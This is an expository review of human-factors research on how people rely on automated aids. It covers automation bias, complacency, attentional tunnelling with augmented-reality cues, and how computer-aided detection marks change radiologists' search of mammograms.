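# Behavioural indicators of automation reliance: scanning order, cross-checking and return to manual work

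## What automation reliance is and why researchers observe behaviour

Automation reliance is the extent to which a person acts on the output of an automated aid, or leaves a task to it, while staying responsible for the result. The aid might be a cockpit warning system, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, a driving assistant or a chatbot. Human factors, a field between psychology and engineering, studies how people work with machines. Its researchers have worried for decades that people come to rely on an aid more than its accuracy warrants, and so miss its mistakes.

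Suppose an operator in a chemical plant's control room uses an aid that monitors the plant's sensors. When something goes wrong, the aid highlights a component on the plant diagram and displays a likely fault, such as a leaking valve. An observer can record what the operator does next. She may look at the highlighted valve first and at the rest of the diagram later, or never; this sequence is her scanning order. She may order the repair at once, or she may first cross-check the diagnosis by opening the flow and pressure readings that would confirm or rule out a leak. She may also return to manual work, tracing the fault herself because she has switched the aid off or because it has broken down.

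None of these behaviours is good or bad in itself. Looking at the valve first is sensible if the aid is usually right. To call the operator over-reliant, an observer needs to know how accurate the aid is, how serious its errors are, and how much time and effort it takes to catch them.

### Reliance, trust and the ways reliance goes wrong

Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse occurs when people rely on automation inappropriately, inadvertently violating the assumptions on which it works. Disuse occurs when they reject what it can do. Lee and See argue that trust influences reliance, especially when a system is too complex to understand completely. Circumstances also influence reliance, so an operator who distrusts the aid may still follow it because three alarms are sounding at once.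 Reliance can also be selective. The same operator may accept every diagnosis of a minor valve fault but check every diagnosis that would mean shutting down the plant.

Over-reliance means relying on an aid more than its accuracy and the consequences of its errors justify. Suppose a wrong repair wastes an hour, and a two-minute check always exposes a wrong diagnosis. If the aid errs once in ten diagnoses, an operator who skips the check loses six minutes on average to save two. If it errs once in a hundred, she loses an average of 36 seconds to save two minutes, so skipping the check is reasonable.

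Under-reliance is the opposite failing. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, connect it with research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err discount its advice even though it outperforms human judgement. An operator who traces every fault by hand because the aid got one wrong last month may do worse than a colleague who never checks the aid.

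Complacency is a narrower idea. It means monitoring or checking an automated system less than a stated standard requires. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), most definitions have three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm, and performs worse as a result. The third element is a problem because it makes complacency depend partly on luck. An operator who ignores her gauges all night counts as complacent only if something breaks. Researchers also disagree about how to set the norm, and much of that disagreement concerns a monitoring experiment from 1993.

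Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. An operator makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice, such as replacing a valve because the aid wrongly identifies it as the fault when the pump is failing. She makes an omission error when the aid gives no warning and she misses the problem, such as a tank overheating while a gauge in front of her shows the temperature rising. Some writers use the term more loosely for any tendency to over-rely on an automated system, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) do in the policy brief *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

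*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a laboratory study that shows both errors. In it, 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Some had no automated aid. Others had one that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none. Yet participants with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall,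 about 89 against 84.

Skitka's definition covers two ways a commission error can happen. The person either does not verify the advice or follows it despite contrary indications. Jovchevski and colleagues call failing to consult contrary evidence weak automation bias, and seeing that evidence but still deferring to the aid strong automation bias. Counting cross-checks can miss the strong form, because an operator might open every relevant reading, see that a valve is sound and still follow the aid's advice to replace it. Jovchevski and colleagues add that automation bias requires contrary evidence to be available. A pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction when no instrument contradicts it has made an error but has not shown automation bias.

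### How much of the task the aid does

Aids differ in how much they take over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sorted the work that a system can do into four classes, usually treated as successive stages. In the control room they would look like this:

| Stage | What the aid does | What is left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
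| Gathering information | Collects sensor readings and highlights abnormal ones | Working out the cause, deciding, acting |
| Analysing it | Names the probable fault | Deciding, acting |
| Choosing an action | Recommends a repair | Accepting or refusing, acting |
| Carrying it out | Closes the valve itself | Supervising, and stepping in |

Within each stage, the aid can do more or less. When it helps to choose an action, it might list five possible repairs, pick one and wait for approval, or pick one and proceed unless the operator vetoes it. The degree of automation rises as the aid moves into later stages and as it does more within a stage. This degree is only a ranking. An aid that names the fault and recommends a repair clearly does more than one that only names the fault, but nobody can say whether an aid that does all of the analysis and none of the choosing does more or less than one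 that does a little of both.

The stage of automation also affects what researchers can observe. When an aid highlights information, they can study scanning order, because the aid has directed the operator's eye. When it names a fault, they can study cross-checks, because the operator can test that claim. When an aid closes valves by itself, the operator has little to do until it stops working, and the useful evidence is how she copes then. Jamieson and Skraaning question the scheme of stages. They agree with Kaber that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want research to move from constrained artificial situations to real operating environments.

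### Why questionnaires and error counts fall short

Asking people how much they depend on an aid is much cheaper than tracking their eyes. Psychologists have built scales of "complacency potential", a general inclination to monitor automation too little. The older scale, from the early 1990s, consists largely of opinions about familiar machines, such as whether one feels safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items about automation in general and gave both scales to 475 people online. The new items fell into two almost unrelated groups, one about handing work to automation when busy and the other about whether monitoring it is worth the effort. The second group included items such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time."

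Merritt and colleagues then asked the same people to imagine being very busy and to say how often they would monitor automation in situations such as riding in a self-driving car. Their answers had almost no correlation with scores on the older scale (−0.08) or the new items about handing over work (−0.07). The items about watching were more strongly correlated with the answers (−0.38), as people who thought monitoring a waste of time said they would do less of it. This correlation accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in the answers, which were themselves predictions about imaginary situations. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the scale against real behaviour, for instance with eye tracking.

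Trust is a poor guide to how people behave with automation. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In experiments that varied an aid's reliability, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence, so the ratings alone would have led a researcher to overestimate the change in behaviour. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people looked less often at an automated monitoring task when they had more trust in its performance. It found no such link for trust based on how the automation works or on what its designers meant it to do. Asking people specifically about performance therefore seems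 to give some indication of where they look, but asking about trust in general gives little indication of how much they depend on the aid.

People's beliefs about an automated aid can differ widely from how they use it. In Skitka's study, the aid gave correct notice of 94 per cent of events, but the students who used it estimated about 81 per cent. They would have appeared sceptical on a questionnaire, yet on average they followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions.

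Questions about specific checks have a different weakness, because people may report checks they did not make. They may misremember, know what a careful worker ought to say, or have glanced at a reading without taking it in. A computer log avoids the first two problems. For example, in one widely used simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, the software records which readings each operator opens before accepting a diagnosis.

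Error counts can miss careless use of an aid, because a careless user makes no errors while the aid is right. If the aid is correct 99 times in 100, an operator who accepts everything unread has about a 61 per cent chance of getting through 50 diagnoses without a mistake, and her results would then look the same as a careful colleague's. Experimenters therefore plant a wrong output after a run of correct ones and watch how the operator responds. The response to this first failure is revealing, but it can be observed only once per person.

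Researchers also need a baseline to judge how many errors come from relying on automation. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and others in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, but so did a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist, so the automated checklist cannot account for all of the errors. Even with a baseline, a count of errors does not show whether a person never looked at the contrary evidence or looked and overrode it. Researchers need a record of what the person did before the error to tell the difference.

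### Attention as a common cause

The most influential account of why people stop checking automation is Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Earlier researchers had mostly treated complacency as a monitoring problem and automation bias as a decision-making problem. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both sets of studies and concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both.

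A control-room operator may have to fill in a log, answer a telephone and adjust a second unit by hand while an automated aid diagnoses faults. If the aid has been right for weeks, she may turn her attention to the manual tasks and look at the sensors less. This causes no problem until the aid fails. If the aid misses a fault and she does too, she makes an omission error. If it names the wrong fault, she lacks the information that would have made her doubt it, and makes a commission error by acting on the diagnosis. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and simple practice did not remove it. In their review, automation bias also affected teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. As Merritt and colleagues note, they allowed that moving attention away from a very reliable aid may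 be a rational strategy.

Evidence suggests that competing tasks do not fully explain automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues point to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found the bias in people with only one task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans. Attention may still be involved, since a radiologist with nothing else to do can search a scan less thoroughly once the software has given an answer. Strong automation bias is harder to explain by attention, because someone who has understood the contrary reading and still defers to the aid has a problem of judgement or excessive trust. The two explanations overlap, however. Parasuraman and Manzey themselves described complacency and automation bias as responses induced by overtrust, and trust may be one reason why attention shifts.

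### Two meanings of "return to manual"

Writers use "return to manual" to mean either a person's decision to stop using an aid and do the task by hand, or the quality of the work that follows. The decision, also called reversion to manual, falls under what Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call "use", the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation. To study it, researchers need an aid that people can turn off. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, distinguishes static automation, which is always present, from dynamic automation, which someone, typically the user, brings in or removes. Operators can ignore a static aid's diagnosis, but they cannot turn the aid off, so an experimenter cannot time when they do.

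Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does a task unaided after working with an aid, whether or not they chose to stop using it. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, compared different ways of dividing a simulated control task between people and automation. People benefited most when the automation carried out the actions, but only while it worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

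An operator's decision to use an aid and her performance without it can suggest different levels of reliance. She may switch off a faulty aid within seconds and then misdiagnose the plant, after a year without tracing a fault herself. Her colleague may be an excellent diagnostician who never turns the aid off. His behaviour is evidence of how much he relies on the aid now. Her poor diagnosis may result from earlier reliance, but it may equally result from a design that gave her nothing to do, or from a lack of skill that predates the aid.

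## Whether people look at cued targets before uncued ones

Scanning order is easiest to study in target search, where a person looks through a scene for objects such as tanks, mines or casualties and an aid marks some of them. The US Army and Navy have paid for much of this research, which is relevant to headsets that draw symbols over a soldier's view of the terrain. Someone who looks first at the marked objects, and at the rest later or never, seems to be depending on the aid. The order alone is weak evidence of over-reliance, because an efficient searcher would also start with the marked objects. Whether the person misses unmarked targets is better evidence.

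### How a cue redirects a search

Without help, people usually find a target among similar-looking objects by inspecting them one after another. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, describe the time this takes with a simple equation:

search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of objects that are not the target, T is the time it takes to inspect and dismiss one of them, and a is the time it takes to confirm the target and respond. The equation divides by two because, on average, the searcher reaches the target about halfway through. If a cue always marks the target, she inspects only that object, and the time falls to a + T. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, with 32 objects placed around a room, such a cue cut the search from about ten seconds to five.

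In those five seconds, the searcher notices the symbol, works out which place it refers to, and turns her eyes or head that way. She then inspects the object and compares it with what she is looking for. If it matches, she reports it; otherwise she goes back to searching the rest of the scene.

The design of the cue affects how long each step takes. An arrow that keeps pointing at the object as the head turns makes the object's location easy to work out. A small overhead map with the target highlighted makes this harder because the searcher has to translate the map into the view in front of her, which added about two seconds in Warden and colleagues' experiment. A box or a reticle (a sighting mark laid over the object) shows the exact location but only helps once the object is in view, so some displays show an arrow first and then switch to a reticle.

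A cue also overrides people's habitual search order. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, had people search a landscape that filled three walls of a room. Without a cue, people tended to turn their heads clockwise, from the centre wall to the right one, and they were slowest to find targets on the left. When an arrow pointed to a land mine, the wall it was on no longer affected how quickly people found it.

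The cue may also affect when people stop searching. Moher and colleagues (2024) point out that people remember poorly where they have already looked and can seldom check every item in a complex scene. Searchers therefore have to decide when they have looked enough, and finding a target quickly at a cued location could lead them to stop sooner.

### What researchers record

The easiest record to collect is the order of reports, the sequence in which a person clicks on, marks or names the targets. But people report a target some time after looking at it, so they may notice an uncued target first and still report the cued one first.

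An eye tracker gives a more direct measure, the time from the start of the search until the gaze first rests on a given target (time to first fixation). Some experiments track the head instead, which is less exact. Yeh and colleagues recorded how often each target passed through the middle of the view, but they warn that a target could cross even the central 15 degrees unnoticed if the eyes were turned to one side. Fixation is also an imperfect measure, because people can look straight at a camouflaged object without recognising it.

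Researchers also count how many uncued targets people find, and some record when people stop searching. The stopping time is informative only if people decide for themselves when to stop, but in many experiments the trial ends as soon as they report one target.

Most studies of search aids use none of these behavioural indicators. *The Impact of Navigation Aids on Search Performance and Object Recall* (2025), a headset study with up to 24 targets in a scene, describes response time as the usual measure of search efficiency. Response time is ambiguous evidence of reliance, because a fast response may mean either that the cue guided the searcher well or that she accepted the marked object without inspecting it.

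### A simple order score

One way to measure scanning order is to pair every cued target with every uncued one and take the share of pairs in which the person reached the cued target first. The score ranges from 0, when the person reached all the uncued targets before any cued ones, to 1, when they reached all the cued targets first, and it averages 0.5 by chance. This score is an illustration, not an established measure in this field.

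Suppose a scene contains two cued and two uncued targets, and a person finds them in the order cued, uncued, cued, uncued. Pairing each cued target with each uncued one gives four pairs. The first cued target came before both uncued ones, and the second came before only the last. The cued target came first in three of the four pairs, so the score is 3/4.

A single trial of this kind proves little. There are six possible orders, which score 1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, and someone who ignored the cues would find both cued targets first in 1/6 of trials. Three such trials in a row would be more convincing, since that would happen by chance only once in 216 times.

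The analyst needs a rule for scoring targets that the person never finds. Suppose one searcher finds both cued targets and then both uncued ones, while another finds the two cued targets and stops. If the analyst treats missed targets as coming last, both searchers score 1, although only the second missed anything. If the analyst leaves missed targets out, the second searcher has no pairs to compare and so no score. In either case, the analyst has to report the misses separately.

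The benchmark of 0.5 is also valid only if people would find the cued and uncued targets equally early without cues. Often they would not, because a target may be brighter than the others, lie where people habitually look first, or be of a kind they expect to see. The best benchmark is the order in which people find the same targets in the same places with the cues switched off.

### A rare target beside a cued one

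The experiment by Yeh and colleagues shows how much the benchmark matters. Their 16 participants, eight civilians and eight Army personnel, searched hilly terrain in a room-sized display while wearing glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display. Tanks, soldiers and land mines each appeared on 30 per cent of trials, one at a time, and participants did not know which to expect. An arrow pointed to every tank and half of the mines, but never to a soldier. When a cued target came into view, a reticle replaced the arrow. The cues were never wrong.

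On the remaining tenth of trials, a nuclear device appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The display never cued the device, but participants were told that reporting it took priority over everything else. As a second task, they had to watch a bar growing across the display and press a button when it passed a marker. After they reported a target, identified it as friend or foe if that applied, and gave its compass direction, the display went dark and the next trial began.

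Participants found cued mines much faster than uncued ones and just as accurately. They also found nearly all of the tanks and soldiers. But they reported the device on only 53 per cent of trials when it appeared beside a cued tank, compared with 72 per cent when it appeared beside an uncued soldier.

Yeh and colleagues call this effect cognitive tunnelling, but later writers mostly call it attentional tunnelling. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, defines it as keeping attention on one source of information or one task for longer than is optimal, and so failing to notice something else or do another task. Aviation researchers had already seen something similar with head-up displays, which project flight information onto the pilot's view ahead. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) describes an early NASA study in which two of eight pilots failed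 to notice an aircraft taxiing onto the runway. The cause was hard to isolate because the head-up and conventional instruments had different formats. Wickens and Long later used the same symbols in both positions, and pilots still responded more slowly to an unexpected aircraft when the symbols were head-up.

Each trial allowed only one report, so the figure of 53 per cent is closer to a measure of order than a detection rate. It shows how often people reported the device before the tank. Someone who reported the tank might have found the device later if the search had continued. If we assume that every other trial ended with a report of the tank, the cued tank came first 47 per cent of the time. On the same assumption, the uncued soldier came first only 28 per cent of the time, 19 percentage points less often than the tank. Judged against a benchmark of 50 per cent instead, the cue would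 seem to have had no effect.

Several things besides the cue could have affected these figures:

- **Salience.** The device stood out from the terrain more than the other targets did, because the experimenters gave it a higher contrast. That should have made it easier to find, so poor visibility is an unlikely reason for the misses.
- **Expectancy.** The device was rare. People failed to report it on 28 per cent of trials even when there was no cue to distract them, although they hardly ever missed a soldier.
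- **Position.** The experimenters placed the device where a searcher turning towards the other target would probably pass over it. This may explain why participants who did report the device did so faster when an arrow was leading them towards a tank.
- **Type of target.** Tanks always had a cue and soldiers never did, so the 19-point difference could partly reflect how tanks and soldiers look. The mines avoid this problem, as half of them had a cue, but the device never appeared beside a mine.

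Some of the difference may also come from search time rather than from attention fixed on the cue. People looking for an uncued soldier took longer than people whom an arrow led straight to a tank, so they had more chance of coming across the device. A better design would cue each target for half of the participants, vary the positions, and let people keep searching after their first report.

Yeh and colleagues also compared symbols anchored to the terrain with symbols at fixed points on the display. The anchored reticle lay over the target, while the fixed one meant only that the target was somewhere in view. People reported the device beside uncued soldiers more often when the symbols were anchored. The trend was the same beside cued tanks but was not statistically reliable, so the experiment gives little reason to think that anchoring the symbols prevents tunnelling.

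### What happens when cues are unreliable, imprecise or cluttered

The cues in the 1998 study were always right, so participants had no reason to doubt them. Yeh and Wickens varied the cues' reliability in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel piloted a simulated unmanned aircraft and looked for camouflaged targets, with cues that were either 100 per cent or 75 per cent reliable. Cues again helped people find the targets they expected and drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller with the less reliable cue. More realistic imagery increased reliance on the cues, but only when the cues were reliable.

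These results suggest that tunnelling depends at least partly on how useful the cue is. When a cue is sometimes wrong, people appear to search more widely and so find more uncued objects. They still trust the cue to some degree. According to Warden, participants in the 2001 experiment accepted a wrongly cued object as the target 40 per cent of the time.

Two related works point the same way, but they come from the same line of research, so they are not independent confirmation. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that people detected more of the unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) had half of their 16 military participants steer through the terrain themselves. Yeh's dissertation attributes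 the effects of steering to the extra demands on people and reports no direct effect on their trust in the display.

*Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) reports two experiments in which participants searched for hidden targets using either a helmet-mounted or a handheld display, with cues that varied in how precisely they gave the target's location. When the display was uncluttered, the helmet-mounted version helped people find cued targets, however precise the cue, because they did not have to keep looking down. It did not help them find uncued targets. When the helmet display also showed irrelevant information, people detected targets less well than with the handheld display, and the difference grew with the amount of data they had to inspect.

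Clutter can also cause missed targets. Symbols in the forward view can hide an object or make it harder to pick out, so a searcher who misses it has not necessarily trusted the aid too much. An experimenter can test for this by keeping the same number of symbols on the display but removing the information about where the target is.

### Headsets and virtual reality

Warden and colleagues used a newer device, an augmented-reality headset that overlays images on a real room. Their 56 participants looked for one target at a time among 48 objects built from coloured toy blocks. They searched without help or with one of three cues: an arrow, an overhead map, or a picture of the target that stayed on the display. The cue was always right for half of the participants and wrong on 17 per cent of trials for the other half. When the arrow was wrong, the target was absent and the arrow pointed to an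 object that closely resembled it. The correct response was to select a plain blue block that meant "not present".

The arrow shortened searches by about ten seconds compared with searching unaided. Participants answered correctly 89 per cent of the time when the arrow was right, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Warden and colleagues interpret this as automation bias. They found it was stronger with the arrow than with the picture, which gave no location, so participants had to compare objects themselves.

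However, checking was unusually slow in this experiment, because a participant might have to search the whole room to be sure that the target was absent. Those who correctly rejected a wrong arrow took about 41 seconds on average, against about 11 for those who accepted it. Participants were also right only about 65 per cent of the time without a cue, and they received no feedback, so they had few ways to learn when the arrow was misleading them. The low accuracy with wrong arrows shows that people followed them, but some may have checked the cued object and failed to spot the difference.

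Warden's dissertation again used a rare priority target. Its three experiments used a wide desktop monitor, an augmented-reality headset, and a walk through a virtual landscape. Participants looked for a routine object, usually with a cue. About one trial in six also included an explosive device, which the aid never cued and participants had to treat as more important. Unlike the 1998 participants, they could select both targets.

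On the desktop monitor, participants missed the explosive on about 48 per cent of trials when the routine object had a cue and on about 43 per cent when it did not, so most of the misses on cued trials would have happened anyway. The difference was not statistically significant, even when Warden pooled all three experiments (p = 0.14), and the plausible range ran from one percentage point fewer misses with a cue to ten points more. If cues caused tunnelling here, the effect was probably much smaller than the 19 points in 1998. One reason may be that participants could keep looking after they had found the cued object. The measurements were coarse, since each person in the first two experiments had only two trials with an explosive and no cue.

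Wrong cues also misled people in these experiments. On the desktop monitor, participants made errors on about 25 per cent of trials with a wrong cue, compared with 13 per cent with no cue. The 25 per cent rate is far lower than the error rate with the wrong arrow in 2023. Among other differences between the tasks, the scene now contained the true target, so participants who doubted the cue could find the target instead of having to establish that there was none.

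In *The Importance of Cueing While Visually Searching a 360 Degree Environment*, Kelley, McMahan and colleagues (2025) had participants in virtual reality search for ten targets among twenty distractors. These appeared among 70 windows and doorways in the surrounding buildings. The system cued one target at a time, whichever was nearest to the participant's field of view. Cues improved performance, and a line from the centre of the view to the target was especially helpful.

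Kelley and colleagues also reviewed earlier headset and handheld studies, whose designs explain why evidence on scanning order is so scarce. Most cued one target at a time, often in a fixed sequence, so the system chose the order. A few cued several targets at once and let the user choose, but most of these had no distractors. One exception, by Seeliger and others, included distractors and focused on gaze within a 180-degree scene. Even with distractors, a study that cues every target has no uncued targets for comparison.

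The experiments differ a good deal in what they can show about scanning order. *Effects of cue reliability on target detection and visual scanning* (White and Davis, 2010), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, is unusual in examining both scanning and detection.

| Study | What it examined | Evidence on scanning order |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues, 1998 | First report on each trial, detection time, head movement | Indirect, from which of two targets people reported |
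| *Display signaling in augmented reality* | Detection of expected and unexpected targets | Detection only |
| Yeh and colleagues, 2003 | Detection of cued and uncued targets | Detection only |
| White and Davis | Target detection and visual scanning | Scanning as well as detection |
| Warden and colleagues, 2023 | Accuracy and time | None, as each trial had one target |
| Warden, 2024 | Misses and times for routine and priority targets | Detection and time only |
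| Kelley and colleagues | Time, accuracy, mental demand, gaze | Gaze data, but the system chose which target to cue |

### Why an efficient searcher starts with the cued target

Warden and colleagues' 2023 figures show how much time a searcher can save by looking at the cued object first. They estimate that participants took about 0.4 seconds to inspect each object. With 48 objects and no cue, a searcher inspects an average of 24.5 objects to find the target, which takes about 9.8 seconds.

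Suppose a searcher has a cue that is right 83 per cent of the time, and that when it is wrong the target is somewhere else in the room. She inspects the cued object first. On the 17 per cent of trials when it is the wrong one, she then has to inspect an average of 24 more. This averages about 5.1 inspections, or two seconds, per search. That is nearly eight seconds less than she would need without the cue, even though she still checks each object before accepting it.

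Starting with the cued object would save time on average even if the cue were much less accurate. The advantage disappears only when the cue is no better than a random guess, which for 48 objects is right about 2 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the searcher can tell a target from a lookalike on inspecting it, and that noticing the cue takes no time. Neither assumption is quite true, but the cue is right so much more often than 2 per cent of the time that starting with the cued object should still save time.

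In a scene with several targets, the order of inspection may make no difference to the total work, because someone who intends to inspect all 48 objects can begin with any of them. If she might run out of time, it makes sense to begin where targets are most likely to be. An order score of 1 is then a sign that she understands how useful the cue is.

People seem to treat scanning order as a strategy. *Effects of cues on target search behavior* (2015) concludes that participants' choice to focus on suspected areas determined how they scanned the screen, how much effort they put into each decision and how accurate they were. Participants said that highly valid cues reduced their effort. The article recommends cues that convey how strong the evidence for a target is, which would let people rank the suspected areas.

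People can also rely on a cue too little. In Warden and colleagues' study, the group given perfectly reliable cues was 92 per cent accurate with the best cue, but would have scored 100 per cent by always following it. The instructions had told participants that the cue was always correct, but also that they should check the object anyway.

Looking at the cued target first can be a poor strategy, because an uncued target may be more urgent, as the nuclear device was in the 1998 study, or the cued target may be able to wait. But searchers lose little by glancing at the cued target first if they then look around before reporting it. Participants in the 1998 study had trouble because reporting a target ended the search.

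### Stronger signs of over-reliance

Missed uncued targets are better evidence of reliance than scanning order, provided that the researcher knows how many targets people miss without cues. If people find 80 per cent of a set of targets without cues, but only 60 per cent of the same targets when the aid marks other objects, the aid has made the search worse. Clutter or lost time could also explain the drop. A researcher can separate these causes by recording gaze, which shows whether the person never looked at the target or looked and failed to recognise it. Computer marks on medical images raise the same question about the unmarked parts of a scan.

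Stopping early is a second sign of reliance. Kelley and colleagues' design is well suited to measuring it because participants did not know how many targets there were and pressed a button when they believed they had found them all. The system recorded a miss for each target they had not marked. A researcher could cue only some of the targets and compare how long people kept searching after finding the last cued one. Someone who stops at once has relied on the aid to mark every target and misses any uncued ones still left. Whether stopping is a mistake depends on how likely it is that targets remain, how serious it would be to miss one, and how much effort further searching would take.

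Warden's desktop experiment offers an indirect measure of how much people search beyond the cued object. The scenes contained 12, 24 or 37 objects. Without a cue, the average search time rose from 3.88 seconds with 12 objects to 6.25 with 37, or about 0.09 seconds per extra object. With a cue, it rose from 2.80 to 3.58 seconds, or about 0.03 seconds per extra object. If people had looked only at the cued object, the number of objects should have made almost no difference. Warden takes the increase as evidence that they looked at some of the others, perhaps to check the cue or to look for the explosive. However, the average with a cue also includes trials where the cue was only a picture of the target, which gave no location, so people had to search for it.

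The third sign is a failure to adjust when the cue becomes less reliable, such as searching the same way whether the cue is right every time or three times in four. The evidence on this is mixed. The 2001 participants missed fewer unexpected targets when the cues were less reliable, so they did adjust. Addleman and Störmer, in *Cue informativeness modulates attention benefits for both target and distractor cueing*, also found that a cue's benefit depended on how informative it was. They used a simpler task, in which a colour predicted the target's colour with 75 or 92 per cent accuracy.

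In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, participants whose cues could be wrong took no longer to respond than those whose cues were always right, even though the instructions had warned them. Warden did find slower responses with unreliable cues on the desktop monitor, at 3.51 seconds against 3.08. But the slower average includes trials with wrong cues, which took longer because people sometimes noticed the error and had to search again. Researchers testing whether people have become more careful have to compare only the trials with correct cues. People who have adjusted to an unreliable aid will spend longer checking on those trials too, because they cannot know in advance which cues are wrong.

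## How computer marks change the search of medical images

Radiologists and endoscopists (doctors who examine the gut with a camera) also search with cues. Detection software marks places on a mammogram, chest X-ray or live colonoscopy video where it finds signs of a tumour or a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer. People who interpret these images, called readers, usually decide for themselves when to stop looking, which participants in many target-search experiments could not do. Researchers can therefore study how readers search the unmarked parts of an image and whether they miss more disease there.

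### How software marks an image, and when readers see the marks

Detection software scores each suspicious region and marks those that pass a threshold. Transpara, a commercial mammography program, scores regions from 1 to 100. It draws diamonds around calcifications (specks of calcium) and circles around soft-tissue lesions, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. In colonoscopy, software draws a box around a possible polyp while the camera is moving, and the box may vanish within a second.

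A lower threshold catches more cancers but also marks more healthy tissue. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) note in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* that R2 ImageChecker, a program from around 2000, marked about 90 per cent of cancers but placed an average of two marks per case. A cancer that such a program misses is an uncued target, whether the program leaves the image blank or marks only the wrong places.

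The reading protocol, which sets when the marks appear, determines what researchers can learn from scanning order. If the marks appear as soon as the image opens, they can influence the search from the first glance, and an eye tracker can record whether readers look at the marked regions first. If readers have to finish an unaided search before seeing any marks, the order of that search cannot show whether the marks guide their attention. They may still search less carefully if they expect the software to help.

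Marks can also appear only on request. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010) describes a workstation on which readers probed a spot and, if the software had a finding there, saw it with a malignancy rating. Because the reader has already found the spot, the software can influence how she judges it but cannot draw her eye to it.

### What researchers measure

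As in target search, a shorter time to first fixation on the lesion suggests that the marks are leading the eye.

Coverage is the share of the breast or lung that the reader's gaze takes in. Its value depends heavily on the method, so figures are comparable only within a study. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), counted the area within 2.5 degrees of each fixation, and their readers covered about a tenth of the breast. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), divided the lungs into small squares and counted every square the gaze path crossed. Their readers' median coverage ranged from 47 to 86 per cent.

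Dwell time is the total time the gaze spends in a region, and researchers can compare it for marked and unmarked regions. A fourth measure is the time between the reader's last look at a mark and the decision. A short interval is ambiguous, like early stopping in target search, because the reader may have neglected the rest of the image or may have already looked it over and have no reason to continue. Coverage helps to distinguish these cases. The studies below mostly report total reading time, which cannot distinguish them.

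### Early evidence of missed unmarked targets

*When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) reports an eye-tracking study of 47 untrained people who looked for a target hidden in visual noise. Some had simulated software that marked 75 per cent of the targets and 10 per cent of the distractors, while others searched without marks. In one experiment, the marks mainly showed where a target might be. People with these marks detected targets better overall, but they missed more of the unmarked targets than people searching without marks did.

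In a second experiment, the marks were meant to help people identify an object rather than locate it. They brought no measurable benefit, but people with marks did not miss significantly more unmarked targets either. People with marks examined less of the image in both experiments, so low coverage alone is not proof of harm.

Alberdi and colleagues had already found a similar drawback among working mammogram readers. They gave 20 readers 60 cases with marks from R2 ImageChecker. Thirty of the cases had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. Nine of these had no marks, and 11 had marks only in the wrong places. The readers did so badly that the researchers then asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software.

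When the software put no marks on an image containing cancer, readers using the software made the correct decision in 21 per cent of cases, against 46 per cent for readers without it. When it marked only the wrong places, the figures were 53 and 66 per cent. Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, the gap for unmarked images remained, at 33 against 54 per cent.

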